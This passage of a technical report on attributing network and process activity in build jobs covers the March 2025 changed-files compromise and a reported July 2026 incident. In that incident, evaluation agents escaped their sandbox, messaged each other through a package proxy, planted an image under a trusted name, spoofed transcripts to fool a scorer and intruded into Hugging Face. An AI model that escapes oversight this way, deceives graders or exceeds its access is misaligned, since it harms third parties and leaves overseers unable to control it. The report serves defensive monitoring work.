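The number m sets how much the history of earlier images counts. With m = 20, it counts as much as 20 runs on the current image. Suppose the company has just rebuilt the image for the test job on build-07, and the threshold is 0.5%. The formula gives these results:

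| Pattern | Share of runs on earlier images | Runs on the new image | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm contacts the package registry | 100% | None yet | 100% |
| The test tool uploads a coverage report | 2% | 50, none with this pattern | 0.6% |
| Python, started by an installation script, contacts the model API | 0% | 50, none with this pattern | 0% |

Only the last pattern triggers an alert. The score ranks connections and is not the probability that an agent made them. Any pattern new to the job scores 0%, even one caused by a routine package update. If 1% of the example company's 20,000 daily runs contained a new pattern, analysts would get 200 alerts a day. Many would have the same cause, such as a new version of a test tool that 60 jobs use, so the company should group alerts by pattern before anyone reviews them.

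### Narrow and broad comparisons

A narrow comparison detects small deviations but has few earlier runs to use, while a broad one has many more but can let one job's normal connections hide another job's abnormal ones. If the 20,000 daily runs come from 400 job definitions, each definition averages 50 runs a day.

| What the company compares | Comparable runs after 30 days | Is the `sync.py` connection new? |
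|---|---|---|
| Destinations of all build jobs | 600,000 | No, because other projects' tests call the model API |
| Destinations of this job | 1,500 | No, because this job's tests call it |
| Program and destination in this job | 1,500 | No, because the tests also run in Python |
| Program, parent and destination in this job | 1,500 | Yes |
| The same, only for the current image | At most 350 if the company rebuilds the image weekly | Yes, but so is every other connection in the first run after a rebuild |

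The last row would be unworkable without the history of earlier images. If each of the 400 jobs normally shows 12 patterns, rebuilding every image weekly would cause 4,800 alerts a week.

Service identity does not help with this connection if `sync.py` uses the same model key as the tests. It would help if the script used a key from another project, because that key would make the pattern new even if the program, parent and destination had all been seen before.

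Some companies already use baselines organized mainly by credential. Elastic recommends a rule that alerts when a long-term AWS key is first used from a given source address. However, the source address is a poor substitute for the job's identity. On ephemeral workers with their own public addresses, almost every job could trigger the rule. If all the workers share one gateway address, the rule would miss a key that one job had stolen from another.

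### Learning, review and retirement

The company should measure the learning period in runs as well as days. If a fraction p of legitimate runs contact a destination, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company therefore needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a destination that 1% of runs use. A job that runs 50 times a day reaches that number in six days, but a nightly job takes ten months. For jobs with few runs, the company has to use history from similar jobs, which makes the comparison broader. If a job publishes a release once a month, its learning period must also last at least a month, however often its other steps run.

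An agent that is already active during the learning period will become part of the baseline, so someone should review the collected patterns before the alerts go live. Twelve patterns for each of 400 jobs make 4,800 entries, but most jobs will share patterns such as npm contacting the package registry. The reviewer can approve the shared patterns together and spend more time on those that appear in only one job.

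The same problem can arise later if an attacker changes a package that the test job installs in every run. By the next evening, the malicious connection would have appeared in 50 runs, and a baseline that accepted any frequent connection would include it. The outline therefore leaves runs with unresolved alerts out of the baseline, but this means a legitimate change keeps causing alerts until someone approves it.

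Baselines should also drop old patterns. Otherwise, if a developer once used a file-sharing site in a build, an agent could use the same site a year later without an alert. But dropping patterns too soon causes false alarms. A seven-day history, like the one in Elastic's rule for unusual domains, would treat a monthly job's destinations as new every month unless another job had used them. A reasonable starting point is to drop a pattern after it has been absent from the job for both 300 runs and 90 days.

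### The changed-files compromise of March 2025

An attack on GitHub users in March 2025 shows how a baseline can work on build jobs. The malicious code ran inside trusted jobs, as an unapproved AI agent might, although the attack did not involve one.

GitHub workflows can include ready-made steps, called actions, from other people's repositories. More than 23,000 repositories used the action `tj-actions/changed-files`, which lists the files that a code change affects. On 14 March 2025, an attacker who had obtained a maintenance account's access token changed the action to print a job's secrets in the build log. Anyone could read these logs if the repository was public.

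Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, reports that StepSecurity's sensor exposed the attack when an unexpected endpoint appeared in a workflow's network traffic. He does not name the endpoint when he describes the alert, but the malicious code downloaded a script from gist.githubusercontent.com, a GitHub address for sharing short pieces of text and code, and he tells customers to search their records for that address. A general list of reputable domains could easily have included the address, which was suspicious only because these jobs did not normally contact it.

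Sharma estimates that the attack began at about 16:00 UTC, and StepSecurity had confirmed by 17:00 that most versions of the action were malicious. GitHub removed the action at 14:00 the next day. In the 21 hours between confirmation and removal, a company's jobs could keep running the malicious code, so its own alerts mattered a great deal.

#### What the process records added

By itself, the destination showed only that a job had downloaded something from GitHub. StepSecurity later ran the malicious action in a test repository, where the sensor's process view showed the download and the Python script that tried to read secrets from the runner software's memory. An action that lists changed files has no reason to read that memory, so the process view left little doubt about the connection's purpose.

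This reproduction shows what an analyst could have learned from process records, but not that those records helped with the original alert. The malicious code passed the script from `curl` directly to Python running with administrator rights, so Python's command line did not name a file. The analyst would have needed records of both the process that supplied the script and the one that ran it.

The process records also cover a part of the attack that the network baseline would have missed. Sharma found no evidence that the malicious code sent the secrets to a remote destination. The secrets appeared in the build log, which a runner sends to GitHub in every job. The only unusual connection was the one that fetched the script. If the attacker had included the script in the action, the runner might not have contacted any new destination, but Python would still have read the runner's memory.

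#### How the version tags misled users

A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag, such as `v35`. The attacker moved most of the action's tags, including very old ones, to a single malicious commit (a recorded version of the code). Users who had chosen a specific version therefore ran the attacker's code, even though their workflow files had not changed. The commit's listed author was Renovate, a familiar tool for automatic updates. The commit had no verified signature, so Sharma thinks the attacker just entered that name.

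Users can protect themselves by referring to an action by its full commit hash, which an attacker cannot move. It is less obvious whether the baseline should group runs by tag or by commit. If the company had grouped runs by tag, the new destination would have stood out against the group's long history. If it had grouped them by commit and ignored earlier commits, the malicious version would have started a new learning period with no alerts.

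The company should record both and compare a new commit with the commits recorded before it, as the formula does for images. It can also look for several tags that suddenly point to the same commit. In this case `v1.0.0` and `v44.5.1` did, though real releases so far apart should not share a commit.

#### How strong the evidence is

StepSecurity credits the detection to a sensor it sells, and it offered customers its own replacement for the action. The claim that the sensor caught the attack is believable because the published code contacts an address that most of these jobs would not need. But Sharma does not explain how the sensor determines which endpoints are expected, how many jobs it was monitoring or how many harmless endpoints it flagged that week. The case shows that a destination baseline can detect a real attack, but not how many false alarms a company would have to accept.

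### OpenAI's alerts before and after the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped from their isolated environment by exploiting weaknesses in supporting software, then gained access to Hugging Face's dataset workers by getting them to process malicious datasets. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosures describe how the intrusion was detected. A separate investigation led by METR, which evaluates AI models, covers the agents' behaviour.

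OpenAI lists several signals from its own systems:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw unauthorised internet access | Not stated |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported port sweeps, which are searches for open services on other machines | Responders linked them to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
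| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a package proxy that agents had overloaded | Responders found that the agents had administrator access, took the proxy offline and revoked credentials |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related API calls by roles belonging to the package proxy | Responders began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The evaluations resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt proxy, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The intrusion into Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI lists no alert from its own monitoring between 5 and 19 July, and the alert on 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems.

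Nobody at OpenAI connected that alert to Hugging Face at first. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the host name of OpenAI's package proxy. The companies linked their incidents by matching these values. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion four days earlier, so exchanging such values sooner might have saved some time.

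### Hugging Face's correlated signals

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts. The company says it identified the intrusion by correlating several signals, and that no single alert exposed it. It does not list these signals, say when the first one appeared or compare the model's performance with ordinary rules. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Since much of the intrusion happened over a weekend, this change may mean that an important alert had waited too long.

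Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its summary as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's accompanying replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613.

Hugging Face reconstructed the 17,613 actions from the agents' logs, which it recovered from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. It then matched the actions to its own records from dataset workers and other systems. The total is therefore not a count of what its sensors recorded. The reconstruction begins two days before OpenAI dates the first command on a dataset worker, so some of the actions took place on other systems. Hugging Face does not report what share of the actions it could have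 found from its own records alone, which would have been the most useful figure for judging its telemetry.

The large number of actions made the intrusion harder to investigate but also left more evidence. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face on the need to "correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agent tried new paths, most of which failed. A baseline should therefore include refused connections and denied requests, since a sudden rise in both on a worker may be easier to notice than the one attempt that succeeds.

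The destinations were less helpful. The compromised workers collected commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site and uploaded the results there. Dataset workers routinely read from and publish to that site, so a baseline of destinations alone might have treated this traffic as normal. The activity was still unusual because a long-running script made a request about every five seconds and started shell commands that dataset conversion should not require. To separate these requests from ordinary dataset traffic, an analyst would have needed to know which process made them and what had started it.

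### What better attribution might have changed

OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks its controls were meant to address. Its report includes several facts that would have made attribution difficult, but it does not measure how much each delayed the response, so the last two columns below are inferences.

| What OpenAI reports | What better attribution might have added | What it would not have solved |
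|---|---|---|
| Many workloads shared one credential for the package proxy | A record of which run made each request | The weaknesses in the proxy |
| Agents' outside traffic left through the proxy | A link from each outside connection to the run that requested it | Someone still had to notice the connection |
| An agent stored its own image in the proxy under a trusted name | An alert for a new digest under an old name | Nothing further, as far as is known, because OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the image |
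| Responders linked the June port sweeps to the evaluation | The individual runs responsible | The decision to let the evaluation continue |

#### The shared credential and the package proxy

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the alert on 5 July. This did not necessarily improve attribution, which also requires giving each job its own credential. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous access tokens, valid for a year, from the rebuilt proxy. Anonymous tokens are even less useful for attribution than shared ones.

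The message board shows another limit of destination baselines. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents wrote messages by creating folders in the package proxy, which required only the permissions for installing packages. Every agent was expected to contact the proxy, so these connections had a normal destination and probably a normal service identity.

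To detect this, the company would have needed a baseline of the requests each job sent to the proxy. The proxy's log is the best source for that baseline. Installing a package mostly involves downloads, so a job that creates dozens of folders should be easy to recognise.

The proxy also needed its own baseline. It normally contacts package registries, but on 8 July an agent used it to reach an open-source project's bug tracker. A rule for new destinations could have flagged this connection without identifying the agent that requested it. The analyst would then have needed the proxy's log to trace the request to a run. OpenAI does not say whether it monitored the proxy's outside destinations in this way.

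#### The substituted image

The image that an agent stored under a trusted name raises the same issue as the moved version tags. A baseline that used only the image name would have compared a container from the new image with runs of the original, while one that used only the digest would have had no history for it. The company should record both and alert when a trusted name resolves to an unapproved digest. It could also keep the substitution from working by starting containers by digest instead of by name.

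#### The June alert

The alert of 27 June is the clearest evidence that attribution was not the only failure. The evaluation continued even though the responders had the most important facts: they knew which evaluation had caused the port sweeps, and they had found that agents were using the package proxy to leave each other messages and to get into other parts of the network.

OpenAI does not explain the advice to let it run. Responders may have given it because port sweeps look normal in a test of hacking skills. A baseline built from earlier hacking tests could have led to the same mistake, since it would contain many sweeps. The responders needed a written limit on what the agents could scan, and a rule for what to do when an agent exceeded it. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the message board's significance, and that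 some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Better attribution might still have made it easier to stop the agents. The evaluation that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. Staff may be more willing to stop the runs that scanned the network than to cancel every run. However, stopping one agent would not have been enough after that date, because others could read what it had posted. Responders would have had to find and stop every run that had used the message board.

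#### Spoofed transcripts

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents could make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained such spoofing on a small scale, seemingly meant to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two statements may concern different runs or logs, and neither report resolves the difference. In either case, a separate sensor would help because it would record the program that actually ran.

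The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's response to the alerts, so it does not confirm OpenAI's account of the June decision. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings but does not specify which findings CrowdStrike confirmed.

### The monitoring changes OpenAI announced

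OpenAI has announced four changes to its monitoring of research systems:

- a common minimum of monitoring for identities, networks and the systems that control its clusters (OpenAI calls this a baseline, but it means a standard set of monitoring rather than a record of normal behaviour);
- more sensors on the machines themselves, to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges;
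- decoys that should never receive legitimate traffic, and automated tests of whether the controls work;
- tools to stop evaluations quickly by workload, type of agent or task.

It is also adding checks for unusual data volumes and data theft on approved network connections. These checks could help with the package proxy, where a normal destination was used in an abnormal way. Decoys should also work well against agents that explore a network, because legitimate jobs have no reason to contact them and the expected number of connections is therefore zero.

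The tools for stopping evaluations depend on attribution. Responders have to stop everything on a machine if a sensor can identify only the machine, but if it can identify the run and its task, they can stop all runs of the same kind, including those on other machines.

OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but it made this assessment after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

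The new response rule may matter more than the extra alerts. When the most serious of these alerts reaches the responders, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the responders established that the activity was real, so the rule would have required a pause if it had covered the port-sweep alert. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

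### Alerting on outcomes

Elastic, which advises companies not to trust everything that an approved agent or worker process starts, names four main outcomes that should still raise alerts there. They apply to the two incidents as follows:

| Outcome | Changed-files compromise | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| A worker starts a shell or a download tool | Yes, but this is normal in a build job | Yes, and this should be rare on a dataset worker |
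| A process collects credentials | Yes, from the runner's memory | Yes |
| Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way | Not reported | Yes, to reach other clusters and services |
| A process contacts an unusual destination | Yes, to download the script | Only in part, because much of the control traffic used Hugging Face's own site |

Both incidents support Elastic's main argument. The malicious code ran under GitHub's runner software in one case and under Hugging Face's dataset software in the other, so a company that trusted everything running under these programs would have exempted both attacks.

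The table also suggests that credential access is a more reliable sign of an attack than an unusual destination. An attacker can often choose a destination the worker already uses, but moving to other systems without collecting credentials is harder. Elastic recommends combining records of credential access on the worker with cluster and cloud audit logs, which can show the use of a stolen credential.

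Credential access still needs a baseline, because legitimate jobs routinely read credentials. Suppose that, among the runs in the earlier example that contact a model API, 30% of legitimate runs and 90% of runs with an unapproved agent read a credential file. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the probability of an agent from 0.2% to only 0.6%. Now suppose the rule counts a read only if the program has not read that credential in comparable runs, and that such reads occur in 1% of legitimate runs and 80% of agent runs. The ratio is then 80, and the probability rises to about 14%.

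Elastic also lists behaviors that may distinguish an agent from a human intruder, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command. It recommends using these only as supporting evidence. This caution is justified on a build worker because ordinary scripts also retry commands and developers often mistype them.

Elastic's evidence for its rules is limited. Without access to Hugging Face's internal records, it matched the rules to public descriptions of the intrusion and demonstrated another product feature on invented data. Elastic sells the product and does not claim complete coverage. It also does not report how often the rules would raise alerts on healthy workers, so a company should first run them without paging anyone and count the alerts.

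Some exemptions will still be necessary, but each should cover a specific pattern, such as npm contacting the company's package registry. Exempting every process descended from npm would also exempt `sync.py`.
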